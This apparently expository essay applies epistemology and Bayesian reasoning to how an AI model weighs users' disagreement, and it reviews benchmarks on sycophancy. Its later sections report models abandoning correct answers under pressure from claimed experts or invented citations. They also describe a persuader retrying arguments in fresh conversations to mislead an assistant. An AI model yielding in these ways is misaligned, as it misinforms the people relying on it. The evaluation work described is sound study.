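Events after training are similar, but the assistant may be confident in an answer that is out of date. Suppose it was 95% sure of a minister's name when its training ended, and now lowers that to 75% because the minister may have left. A user who is right about such things 90% of the time says that the minister has gone. The assistant's confidence in the old name should then fall to 25%. If it had not allowed for the passage of time, its confidence would have fallen only to 68%, and it would have kept the old name.

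Knowing more is different from judging better. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates the two with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster has all your information and more, and interprets it well, you should adopt her probability of rain. But suppose you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and she gives rain a 5% chance. You may trust her judgment completely and still reject her 5%, because she doesn't know about the seeding. You should believe what she *would* believe if she knew. Elga writes this as

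P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where P′ is the advisor's set of credences and X is the information you have that she lacks.

Users often have better information than the assistant but not better judgment. If someone says their new tablets are giving them headaches, they know about the headaches, but the assistant may know more about the tablets. It can accept that they have headaches and still question whether the tablets are the cause. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even towards an expert. For example, you would doubt a weather forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants.

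### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreements in which neither side knows more. They call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if, roughly, they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Their track records are equally good, and neither is unusually tired or drunk. Even philosophers who generally favour standing firm tend to agree that the first friend should no longer be much more confident in $43 than in $45. They disagree about which other cases should be treated the same way.

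Elga defends the *equal weight view*, that you should think yourself no more likely to be right than a peer who disagrees with you. He imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge just by comparing your lists. It would be absurd to conclude this without knowing which horses won.

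Giving a peer's opinion equal weight can still leave you closer to your own answer, or more confident than either of you was. Under Elga's full rule, you should be as confident that you're right as you would have been before thinking about the disputed question, had you known the circumstances of the disagreement. If you knew beforehand that your friend couldn't think straight in hot weather, you can favour your own answer on a hot day. If your friend says your share of a modest dinner is $280, you can favour your $28, because answers that strike you as absurd usually are. In an example from Christensen, someone who is 0.92 confident and learns that a peer is 0.91 confident should become more than 0.92 confident, because the peer's similar conclusion makes a mistake less likely.

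Christensen argues that the debate depends on a principle he calls Independence, which is that you shouldn't use the reasoning behind your own answer to judge how reliable someone else is on a disputed question. Otherwise you could say, "She disagrees with me, but I'm right, so she must be wrong," and even a beginner could dismiss any number of experts this way.

Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view throws away the original evidence. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, regardless of which one reasoned well. Now suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but the peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 and settle on 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that two mistakes could make 0.8 reasonable.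 Christensen replies that the peers may have responded correctly to their disagreement while still failing to follow the original evidence, which gives them a reason to lower their credence.

Kelly's alternative is the *total evidence view*, which counts both the original evidence and the opinions. His example is a mathematician who correctly proves a famous conjecture, but whose colleagues all say the proof is unsound. The mathematician should still lose some confidence, because people often can't tell when they have made a mistake. But a genuine proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to recognize it should count for less than the proof itself. The colleagues' opinions should count for more as more of them independently reject the proof.

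*Steadfast views* allow a person to keep their original belief unchanged in at least some disagreements between peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) sets out several grounds for them. You might have an insight that you can't communicate, you might be entitled to a basic trust in your own faculties, or the evidence might permit more than one reasonable conclusion. Both people can claim the first ground. In Richard Feldman's example, two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window, and one seems to see the dean standing on the lawn while the other sees nobody. Since each has a private experience, having one gives neither of them a reason to favour their own.

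Jennifer Lackey takes the middle position that you can stand firm if your belief was very well justified to begin with. If a colleague suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4, you should suspect that something is wrong with the colleague. Christensen responds with a lottery example. You are almost certain that your friend's ticket has lost, because there are a million tickets and you have checked the numbers yourself. Then your friend checks them and shouts "I won!" You should become much less confident that the ticket lost, despite your excellent justification. The likelihood ratio explains why this case differs from the arithmetic one. People with losing tickets very rarely say they have won, so the shout is strong evidence even against very long odds.

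### Evidence about one's own reliability

The friend who gets $45 gives you evidence about the bill and also that you may have made a mistake. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) examines this second kind of evidence, which bears on a claim through the reliability of someone's thinking about it. A doctor who learns that she has been awake for 36 hours should be less confident in a diagnosis she has just made, although her lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness. In another example, someone solves an easy logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people fail at such puzzles while feeling clear-headed. They should lose most of their confidence in their answer, even if their reasoning was flawless.

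The effect of higher-order evidence depends on whose thinking it concerns. A friend who hasn't drunk any coffee can know all about the drug and still be sure of the puzzle's answer. For the same reason, you can't use your own opinion to check itself. If you calculate $43, you learn nothing more about the bill by reflecting that you got $43, but you would learn something if your friend got $43 too. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, showing Gemma its own answer made it less likely to change that answer, even though seeing it again added no evidence that it was correct.

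Higher-order evidence can also be misleading. Christensen accepts that a perfect reasoner who is wrongly told she has been drugged should doubt conclusions that her other evidence fully supports. An assistant that takes challenges seriously will likewise sometimes lose confidence in well-supported answers.

The assistant can often regain confidence by checking its answer again. A user who objects without giving a reason suggests that there is a mistake but doesn't say where, so rechecking the work is usually more useful than adjusting the confidence again. Suppose the assistant's confidence is 0.57 after the challenge, and it recalculates by a different method. If this check would catch 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 5% of right ones, passing it raises the confidence to 0.86, higher than before the user objected. Repeating the original method would raise it less, because the assistant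 could make the same mistake twice.

### Which of these assumptions fit a model and a user?

An assistant and its user are rarely peers in the philosophers' sense, since they have different evidence and the assistant usually knows little about the user's record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating a disagreement like one between peers when neither party seems better placed to judge. An assistant that did this with every stranger would give each contrary opinion as much weight as its own.

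But an assistant can know more than this about who is more likely to be right. Its developers can measure how often its answers are right at each level of confidence, and how often users are right when they contradict those answers. Using these figures doesn't violate Independence, because they come from other questions. Elga explicitly counts each party's confidence among the circumstances of a disagreement.

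This can make a large difference. Suppose an assistant and a user are each right on 80% of two-answer questions. On the questions the assistant answers with the highest confidence, it is right 99% of the time and the user is still right 80% of the time. If they disagree on one of these, and their mistakes are independent, the assistant should be 96% confident in its own answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction, between people who are equally likely to judge a claim correctly and people who would be equally likely to be right *if they disagreed*.

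Kelly's point applies when the assistant still has access to its evidence. If a yearbook table supports its answer, the table is still evidence for it when a user disagrees about what the table shows. But a model that has misread the table may be just as confident as one that has read it correctly. Developers can apply Elga's view using only measured reliabilities, but to apply Kelly's they also need a model that can detect, at least sometimes, when its reasoning is good. The philosophical dispute remains open, and *More Hope for Conciliationism* reports that views calling for large concessions to peers have attracted mostly criticism since the early debate. In most conversations, though, the estimate of the user's reliability on the question will matter more than the choice between these theories.

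### Arguments that add no data

Suppose an assistant says that 221 is a prime number, and the user replies, "13 × 17 = 221." The assistant should change its answer completely, even though the user has supplied no new observation, only a product that follows from arithmetic the assistant already knew.

A perfect reasoner would never need such a reply. Real reasoners haven't drawn every consequence of what they know, which Christensen treats as a second way of being fallible, separate from having too little evidence. A reply can help them because checking a step is often easier than finding it. Kelly's mathematician, working alone in a study, went from no firm opinion to near certainty just by finding a proof. Such a change is plainly reasonable, although it is hard to represent with the standard rules of probability, as the example of Einstein and Mercury showed.

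If an argument is easy to check, it hardly matters who offers it. A user who is wrong nine times out of ten can still show that 221 is not prime. The assistant may miss a flaw in a long or subtle argument, but it can still treat the result of its own check as evidence. Suppose it finds no flaw in 95% of the arguments that users offer for true claims and in 20% of those they offer for false ones. An argument in which it finds no flaw should then multiply the odds of the conclusion by 4.75. If it found no flaw in 60% of the arguments for false claims, the factor would be only about 1.6. The worse an assistant is at finding flaws, the less an argument it can't fault should change its confidence. The change should be smaller still if someone selected the argument for being hard to fault, a problem the next section discusses.

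A flawed argument usually leaves its conclusion about as probable as it was before, because people often offer bad arguments for true claims. The flaw counts against the claim only to the extent that the user would probably have had a better argument if the claim were true.

### Combining what is said with who says it

*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) uses Bayes' rule to explain why arguments of the same form can be weak or strong depending on their content. It covers textbook "fallacies" such as the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. The missing correction note in the previous section supported the yearbook figure only because the publisher would probably have printed one if the figure had been wrong. If the publisher never issued corrections, the lack of a note would not support the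 figure at all.

The reliability of the source also matters. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that content and source should interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. In the yearbook example, suppose the assistant can't see the list of corrections, and a user says there is a note beside the figure. A careful user says this exactly when there is a note, while a careless one says it half the time, whether or not there is a note. Now suppose the user instead reports a complaint about the figure on a website where about 80% of wrong figures and 40% of right ones get complaints. The table gives the factor by which each report should multiply the odds that the figure is wrong.

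| Probability that the user is careful | User reports a correction note | User reports a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A 10% chance of carelessness removes more than half the force of the report about the note, but hardly weakens the report about the complaint. An assistant therefore can't score content and source separately and add the scores. In experiments by Hahn and colleagues, people's ratings of argument strength depended on the content, the source and the combination of the two, broadly as the Bayesian account predicts.

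What a source says can also change how reliable it seems, as with the forecaster and the eggplants. Suppose a user is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or someone guessing between two answers. The user contradicts an answer that the assistant holds with a credence of 0.95. The user's average reliability is 0.7, so the assistant's credence should fall to 0.89. The contradiction also lowers the probability that the user is an expert from 0.5 to 0.22, and the assistant can apply this lower estimate to what the user says about other matters. But if the assistant also used it to discount the original objection, its credence would end at 0.93, because it would have counted its own opinion twice. Christensen's Independence principle rules out this kind of self-serving reasoning.

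## When is it reasonable to hold firm against apparent evidence?

An assistant reasons in a circle if it discounts an objection merely because the objection contradicts its answer. Yet a simple argument seems to show that it should do this whenever it knows its answer is correct. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented the argument in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973.

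### The dogmatism paradox

Kripke's own text appeared in 2011. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his steps, which can be put like this:

1. I know that p is true.
2. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. So I know that any evidence against p is misleading.
4. If I accept such evidence, I will lose a true belief or gain a false one, and this is the only result I care about avoiding.
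5. If I know that an action leads to the one result I want to avoid, I should resolve now not to take it.
6. So I should resolve now not to let any evidence against p influence me.

The conclusion allows people to dismiss any evidence against something they know, even though the steps look harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example by Roy Sorensen. I know that my car is in the parking lot, and then Doug, a reliable colleague, says he saw a car just like mine being towed away. By the argument, I can dismiss Doug's report as misleading, along with a phone call from the towing company and even the sight of the empty space.

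Harman replied that people can lose knowledge by learning more. Before Doug speaks, I know that any evidence that the car isn't there is misleading. After he speaks, I may no longer know that the car is there, in which case I also no longer know that his report is misleading.

Some invented numbers show where the reasoning fails. I am 99% sure that the car is in the lot. Doug would report a tow with probability 0.5 if it had happened and 0.001 if it hadn't. Before I hear from him, I can be 99.5% sure that he either won't report a tow or will be wrong if he does. This doesn't justify ignoring a report, because nearly all of that confidence comes from the likelihood that he won't make one. If he does report a tow, the probability that he is wrong is only 0.17.

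Most epistemologists accepted Harman's reply, but Salow (2024) points out in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that it only rules out ignoring evidence I already have. It doesn't explain why I shouldn't avoid evidence while I still know that it would mislead me. I could take a pill that stops me changing my mind, for example, or keep away from anyone who disagrees. The usual answer is that almost everything we know has some chance of being false. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes an agent's decisions worse on average, judged by the agent's own probabilities, so even someone who is 99% sure has no reason to avoid it.

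Salow thinks the puzzle can be solved without probabilities. Someone who reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won last night normally also believes that the *Guardian* will report a win. They may suspect that some less reliable paper got the result wrong, but that paper wouldn't change their mind. So in ordinary cases, people who firmly believe something don't think they might meet strong evidence against it, and they have no such evidence to avoid.

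Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, credits Maria Lasonen-Aarnio with raising another difficulty. If the evidence against p is too weak to destroy my knowledge that p, Harman's reply doesn't apply, and I seem free to ignore that evidence. Simpson rejects step 3 instead. A student can know from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow and still be unable to conclude that all contrary evidence would be misleading, because she realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was off, she should believe the friend. Weak evidence is less of a puzzle for an agent with credences, because it lowers the credence a little.

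*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* argues that dogmatism about what one knows is reasonable for someone who cares only about not losing true beliefs or gaining false ones. This is hard to use as advice because people and language models often think they know things they don't. An agent that dismisses counterevidence whenever it feels sure will keep its confident mistakes as well as its knowledge.

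Ignoring weak counterevidence can also make an agent too confident. When Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge using tiny charged droplets, he left out some droplets whose values were far from the plausible range. Rachel Fraser worries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this is circular, because a theory is used to remove the data that disagree with it, and the remaining data then seem to support it more strongly. Others see it as sensible quality control. Discarding data is easier to defend when there is a separate reason to distrust them, such as a faulty instrument.

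The same distinction applies to an auditor who expects a company to hand over a biased list of facts. The auditor can reasonably give the list little weight because of what they know about how the company compiled it, but not just because they were already sure of the conclusion.

### Is believing something a reason to keep believing it?

A milder defence of firmness is *epistemic conservatism*, the view that holding a belief is itself some reason to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* distinguishes this from two related views. Harman held that a person may keep a belief as long as there is no special reason to give it up. Lawrence Sklar held that a person needn't drop a hypothesis just because a rival fits the evidence equally well.

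The main objection to treating a belief as a reason for itself is that this counts the original evidence twice. Suppose a statistical table raises an assistant's odds that the answer is China from 1 to 4, so its credence should be 0.8. If the assistant then counts its belief as another reason and doubles the odds to 8, its credence rises to 0.89, although it has learned nothing new. It could then use the stronger belief to justify a further increase.

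Conservatism is more attractive when the original evidence is gone. Most people believe that India has more inhabitants than the United States, but few remember where they learned it, and it would be absurd to give up the belief for that reason. David Christensen compares this with a person who flips a coin, doesn't look at it, and decides to believe it landed tails. Neither person can cite any evidence, but only the belief about India is reasonable. Christensen argues that people have background reasons to trust that belief, because they probably got it from a reliable source and nobody has contradicted it since. So merely holding a belief doesn't help justify it, but the way a person came to hold it matters.

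A language model's weights may store the fact that China grows the most rice without storing which documents it came from. The model's confidence in that fact then summarizes evidence it can no longer inspect, and the model should give that confidence as much weight as its accuracy on similar questions justifies. If the documents are still in the context, the model should weigh them once and not count its earlier conclusion as additional evidence.

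Schwarz's *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* defends keeping beliefs when the evidence for them deteriorates. Dropping a belief that better evidence once supported would predictably make an agent less accurate. For example, an assistant in a long conversation may lose an early document from its context but keep a note of what it concluded. It should not return to its original uncertainty just because the document is gone, though the note should also record how strongly the document supported the conclusion.

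Practical limits are another reason to hold firm. *Conservative treatment of evidence* argues that practical rationality can require people to stop investigating a question and to examine evidence against their beliefs more closely than evidence for them. Checking takes time, and an assistant can't reopen every settled question whenever someone asks. But whichever evidence arrives first may then have too much influence, so two assistants that read the same two documents in different orders could reach different answers.

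### Evidence that someone has selected

The strongest reason to discount apparent evidence is that someone chose it to persuade. Suppose ten studies have tested a claim. Each study independently comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. An advocate shows three positive studies if at least three exist, and otherwise shows nothing.

The assistant should consider how likely the advocate was to have three positive studies to show. That probability is 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.62 if it is false, so the odds should rise by a factor of only 1.6, which takes an assistant that started at 0.5 to a credence of 0.62. Taken at face value, each study would double the odds, so the three together would multiply them by 8 and raise the credence to 0.89. All three studies may be genuine and well conducted, but the advocate would usually have found three like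 them even if the claim were false.

The correction depends on how many studies the advocate could choose from:

| Studies in existence | Chance of having three positive ones if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Factor by which the odds should rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

An assistant often doesn't know this number and can't find it by reading the three studies more carefully. It can ask the advocate how they chose the studies, or search for the others itself.

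If the advocate always shows every positive study, the assistant can infer from seeing only three that the other seven were negative. Together, the ten results multiply the odds by about 0.16, so the assistant's credence should fall from 0.5 to 0.14. The same three studies can therefore strongly support the claim, weakly support it or count against it, depending on how the advocate chose them.

Economists study such cases as *persuasion games*. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes these as games in which sellers try to influence buyers by providing information that the buyers can verify. The seller can't lie but can leave things out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision maker who understands the parties' motives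 and knows what information is relevant may not need competition. A decision maker without this understanding generally can't rely on competition alone, but competition helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Competition can help, as the ten-study example shows if we add an opponent who presents three negative studies whenever at least three exist. A naive assistant that takes all six studies at face value multiplies the odds by 1.5, while one that allows for both sides' selection multiplies them by 1.3. The naive assistant is now almost right, although it was badly wrong when it heard only one side. But both have learned very little. If each side had shown every study that favoured it, the assistants would have seen all ten and could have counted them.

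When a user argues for one answer, often nobody in the conversation argues against it. An assistant can partly make up for this by looking for opposing arguments itself, which is usually more informative than guessing how much to discount the user's arguments.

### Persuasion when nothing is hidden

Someone who allows for how an advocate selected the evidence can reach the right credence and still be influenced by the advocate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate each defendant but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works, updates by Bayes' rule, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

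Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and it clears the other 40. An implicated defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this result.

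The judge's credences are correct throughout. They average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.3, the same as before the investigation, as conservation of expected evidence requires. But the judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone, so the information has helped only the prosecutor.

The prosecutor gains because the judge has to choose between two verdicts, and the choice changes when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. If the judge announced that probability instead, no honest investigation could raise its average above 0.3. An assistant that gives only its most probable answer is in the judge's position. Stating its confidence makes it harder to exploit, as long as the people who rely on it don't apply a threshold of their own. The assistant could also ask for a better investigation, since a test that perfectly separated the guilty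 from the innocent would let the judge get all 100 verdicts right.

### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for learning from others whose interests differ from their own, a problem people face constantly. They describe vigilance as the opposite of *blind* trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going and take more care when someone behaves oddly.

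Vigilance towards a source means assessing both its competence and its honesty. The reliability estimates in the previous section combined the two, but they can change separately. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, because she knows just as much but now has a reason to mislead. An assistant should likewise treat a manufacturer's claims about its own product differently from its engineers' claims about physics.

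People also check whether a message fits with what they already believe. When it doesn't, they can reject the message, change their belief or lower their confidence in both. A drunk stranger's report of a white elephant around the corner gives us little reason to believe there is one. But if a man who looks about 22 says he is 29, we should normally believe him.

Vigilance also affects what other people say. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are reliable largely because listeners would otherwise catch them out. If a widely used assistant repeats any claim that comes with an impressive-looking document, people who want to spread false claims have a reason to produce such documents. Holding firm can therefore improve the evidence the assistant receives in future, a benefit we miss if we consider only one conversation.

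### Firmness as a policy

Sometimes an agent can't tell a sound argument from a persuasive bad one. In Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), a friend in business complains that job applicants lack the basic skill of believing arguments, because they don't accept a conclusion even when given a valid argument for it. Alexander defends the applicants, describing how he read unorthodox theories of ancient history and was convinced by each one, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. The theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. For a reader in this position, finding an argument convincing is only weak evidence that its conclusion is true, and staying with the expert consensus is safer.

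The assistant from the previous section finds no flaw in 95% of arguments for true claims and 20% of those for false ones, so an argument it can't fault should normally multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4.75. But a persuader can write ten arguments, try each in a fresh conversation, and use one that works. If the assistant's chances of missing each flaw are independent, the persuader will find a successful argument for a false claim 89% of the time. Success is almost certain for a true claim, so the factor falls to about 1.1. A claim that started with a probability of 0.1 should rise only to 0.11, however convincing the argument seems.

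So far this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. It becomes a policy when the agent expects to judge a whole class of arguments badly, and so discounts them all without judging each one. A record of being fooled is higher-order evidence, like the drugged coffee in the previous section, and it can justify distrusting one's own sense that an argument is good.

But an agent that holds firm also rejects good arguments. Suppose an assistant receives 100 arguments against its answers and can't find a flaw in any of them. Strangers promoting unorthodox theories sent 60, of which 5 are right, and programmers discussing their own code sent the other 40, of which 30 are right.

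- An assistant that accepts every argument ends up with 65 wrong answers.
- One that rejects every argument ends up with 35.
- One that rejects the strangers' arguments and accepts the programmers' ends up with 15.

Blanket firmness is better than blanket openness here only because most of the arguments are bad. Even the best of these policies leaves the assistant wrong in the 5 cases where a stranger was right, and it will stay wrong if every later correction also comes from a stranger. The policy is therefore hard to justify when the assistant could check an argument by running the code or looking up a source. It is easier to defend when checking is impossible, the topic attracts skilled persuaders, and the assistant can fall back on a reliable consensus.

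### Holding a belief and keeping a commitment

An agent can accept that an argument is probably right and still refuse to act on it. Suppose a user argues that an assistant should delete a backup, and the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance the user is right. If a wrong deletion would be ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the assistant should delete the backup only if it thinks that chance is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 80% it should refuse, but it can still tell the user that they are probably right.

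A *commitment* goes further, because the agent decides in advance how it will act and doesn't recalculate each time. A bank may require its clerks to call customers back on a known number before making a large transfer. A clerk has to call back even when certain that the caller is genuine, because a skilled fraudster would create the same certainty. The rule delays real customers, who sometimes need the money at once. But it doesn't require the clerk to believe that the caller is a fraud or to ignore anything the caller says.

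Kripke's paradox concerns a resolution about belief, which is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob Beddor's argument that it is irrational to intend to avoid counterevidence, because it is irrational to intend to do something you can foresee will be irrational. The argument rests on a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which someone will pay you a million dollars as soon as you intend to drink, tomorrow, a toxin that will make you ill for a day. You can't rationally form the intention, because you know that once you have the money you will have no reason to drink.

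Commitments about action face a similar problem, since an agent may become convinced that breaking the rule would be better this time. The clerk still has a reason to follow the rule, because it was made for cases where someone is convinced they should break it. Developers can also train an assistant in advance to keep a commitment, and a later section discusses how they write such commitments down.

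Protecting a belief can occasionally have practical benefits. In *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox*, a man has to jump from the 13th floor of a burning building and can do it only if he believes he has the nerve, so he sensibly avoids thinking about the height. An assistant that answers factual questions gets no such benefit. Its users want to know what the evidence supports, so a commitment to keep saying "China" whatever the yearbook showed would only make its answers less accurate.

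## How can good and bad changes of answer be measured separately?

The simplest way to test an assistant is to object to its answers and count how many it changes. But that count lumps together changes made under pressure and changes made because of good evidence. Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. A tester then pressures them to drop the right answers and gives them good evidence against the wrong ones.

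| Assistant | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Answers changed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 50 (10%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 30 | 70 |
| B | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 | 50 |
| C | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 | 30 |

All three changed 30% of their answers, but A improved, B stayed the same and C got much worse. Two rates distinguish them: the share of right answers that an assistant abandons under pressure, which should be low, and the share of wrong answers that it corrects when it receives evidence, which should be high.

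Each rate has its own denominator, so a difference in initial accuracy doesn't distort it. If A had started with 90 right answers out of 100 and kept the same two rates, it would have abandoned 9 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones. Its overall rate of change would have been 14% instead of 30%, even though it responded to pressure and evidence the same way.

A tester who reports only the first rate can mistake a harmful remedy for a good one. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested a safeguard on two small open models. Whenever a model reversed an answer, the safeguard asked it the question again in two new conversations. If the two replies matched, the safeguard returned that answer. Otherwise, it gave none. Cases in which a model stuck to a false answer fell from 2 in 200 to zero. But on a separate set of genuine corrections, correct answers fell from 163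 in 200 to zero, because the new conversations left out the correction as well as the pressure.

### Three benchmarks

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to separate good changes of answer from bad ones. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers. The objections came in four strengths: bare disagreement, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation. They called a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive".

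The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, and Fanous and colleagues count all of these changes as sycophancy. But about three quarters of the changes improved the answer. These progressive changes occurred in 43.52% of cases, while regressive changes, which made the answer worse, occurred in 14.66%. Bare objections produced the most progressive changes, and objections with citations produced the most regressive ones.

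Both figures are shares of all cases rather than the paired rates, so they depend on how often the models were right to begin with. A progressive change also doesn't show that a model recognised good evidence, because a model that changes every answer under pressure will change its wrong ones too. Yang and colleagues focused on the regressive rate when they reused the design to compare stages of training.

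*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items in eight subject areas. It applies three kinds of pressure (doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion), each in three wordings. Suppose one assistant accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 85% of wrong ones, while another accepts 60% and 10%. The second is less willing to update but far more selective. Sinha tested seven widely used assistants and found that willingness to update did not by itself imply selectivity. A bare suggestion contains no argument, so the test mainly measures whether a model can recognise the right answer once someone points to it.

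In *PARROT*, Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025) give the most detailed classification of outcomes. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, each in two versions. One was neutral, and the other ended with a confident claim by a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option was correct. They sorted each pair of answers into one of eight outcomes. The table gives the counts for an old model and a newer one.

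| Answer without the claim | Answer with the claim | Name of the outcome | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Robust correct | 238 | 1,191 |
| Right | The claimed option | Sycophantic compliance | 698 | 7 |
| Right | Another wrong option | Eroded correctness | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, already the claimed option | The same | Reinforced error | 125 | 35 |
| Wrong, not the claimed option | The same | Stubborn error | 15 | 45 |
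| Wrong, not the claimed option | The claimed option | Convergent error | 222 | 5 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option, not the claimed one | Confused drift | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Self-correction | 1 | 14 |

The first paired rate comes from the top three rows. GPT-4 abandoned 701 of its 939 right answers (75%), and GPT-5 abandoned 10 of 1,201 (0.8%). Çelebi and colleagues' headline figure is instead the "follow rate", the share of all questions on which the model gave the claimed option, which was 80.3% for GPT-4 and 3.6% for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave the claimed option in 47 answers, but it had chosen the same wrong option in 35 of those cases without the expert's claim, so the claim can have changed its choice in only 12.

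The second paired rate can't be calculated from this table, because every claim was false. GPT-5's 14 self-corrections were not responses to a correction, and its 45 stubborn errors don't show that it would have ignored one.

### Correct answers or warranted ones?

These benchmarks score a change of answer by whether the new answer is correct. This can penalise a model for responding sensibly to credible but mistaken evidence. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.6 in option A and divides the rest equally between B, C and D. A physician who is right on 90% of such questions says B. By the formula for testimony with four options, this multiplies the odds of B by 27 and raises its credence from 0.13 to 0.81, so the assistant should switch. If B turns out to be wrong, the benchmarks count the switch as sycophantic compliance. An assistant that started with a credence of 0.99 in A should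 have kept its answer, and would deserve that criticism if it switched.

Scoring by correctness still has advantages. It is easy to do, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the evidence was worth, and users want correct answers. On average, it also agrees with scoring by whether the evidence warranted the change, if the sources in a test are right as often as their descriptions imply. An assistant that gives a 90% reliable source its proper weight will sometimes be misled, but no other policy should get more answers right over many questions. The two standards disagree when a tester makes every expert wrong, because a model can then get the best correctness score by ignoring experts.

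Judging by warrant avoids this problem, but testers then have to decide how much support the assistant had when it answered. An anonymous user's claim to be a physician deserves less weight than a known physician's opinion, and testers could reasonably disagree about how much less. They can settle this by stating the source's reliability in the prompt, as Yang and Yeung do. They can also ask the model to rate the strength of the evidence, or remove the evidence, in which case the answer should hardly change.

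### Holding a model to its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get the strength of the evidence from the model. They used questions without certain answers: how an unfinished conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a given country would find some behaviour acceptable. For each question, they asked the model for several probabilities in separate prompts:

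1. the prior, P(X), which is the probability of an outcome X, such as two people reaching a deal
2. the likelihoods, P(E | X) and P(E | not-X), which are the probabilities of some piece of evidence E with and without that outcome
3. the posterior, P(X | E), which is the probability of the outcome given the evidence.

The first two items determine what the third should be. Writing P\* for the posterior that Bayes' rule implies:

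P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not-X) × (1 − P(X))]

If a model gives a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2, its posterior should be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. If it states 0.65, it has updated too little by its own standards. The tester can detect this without knowing whether the two people reached a deal.

Atwell and colleagues measured the effect of opinions by asking for the posterior in three ways. The neutral version mentioned nobody's view. The third-party version said that someone with an ordinary first name believed X would happen, and the user version replaced the name with "I". A third party's opinion is also evidence, so the extra shift when the same opinion comes from the user measures sycophancy better than the total shift from the neutral version.

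They then calculated two metrics. The *descriptive* metric is the change in log-odds between two versions, for example:

user effect = log-odds of X in the user version − log-odds of X in the third-party version

The *normative* metric measures whether the opinion moves the model closer to P\* or further from it. The Bayesian error is the root mean square difference between the stated posteriors and P\* in a given version. The metric is the Bayesian error in one version minus the Bayesian error in another.

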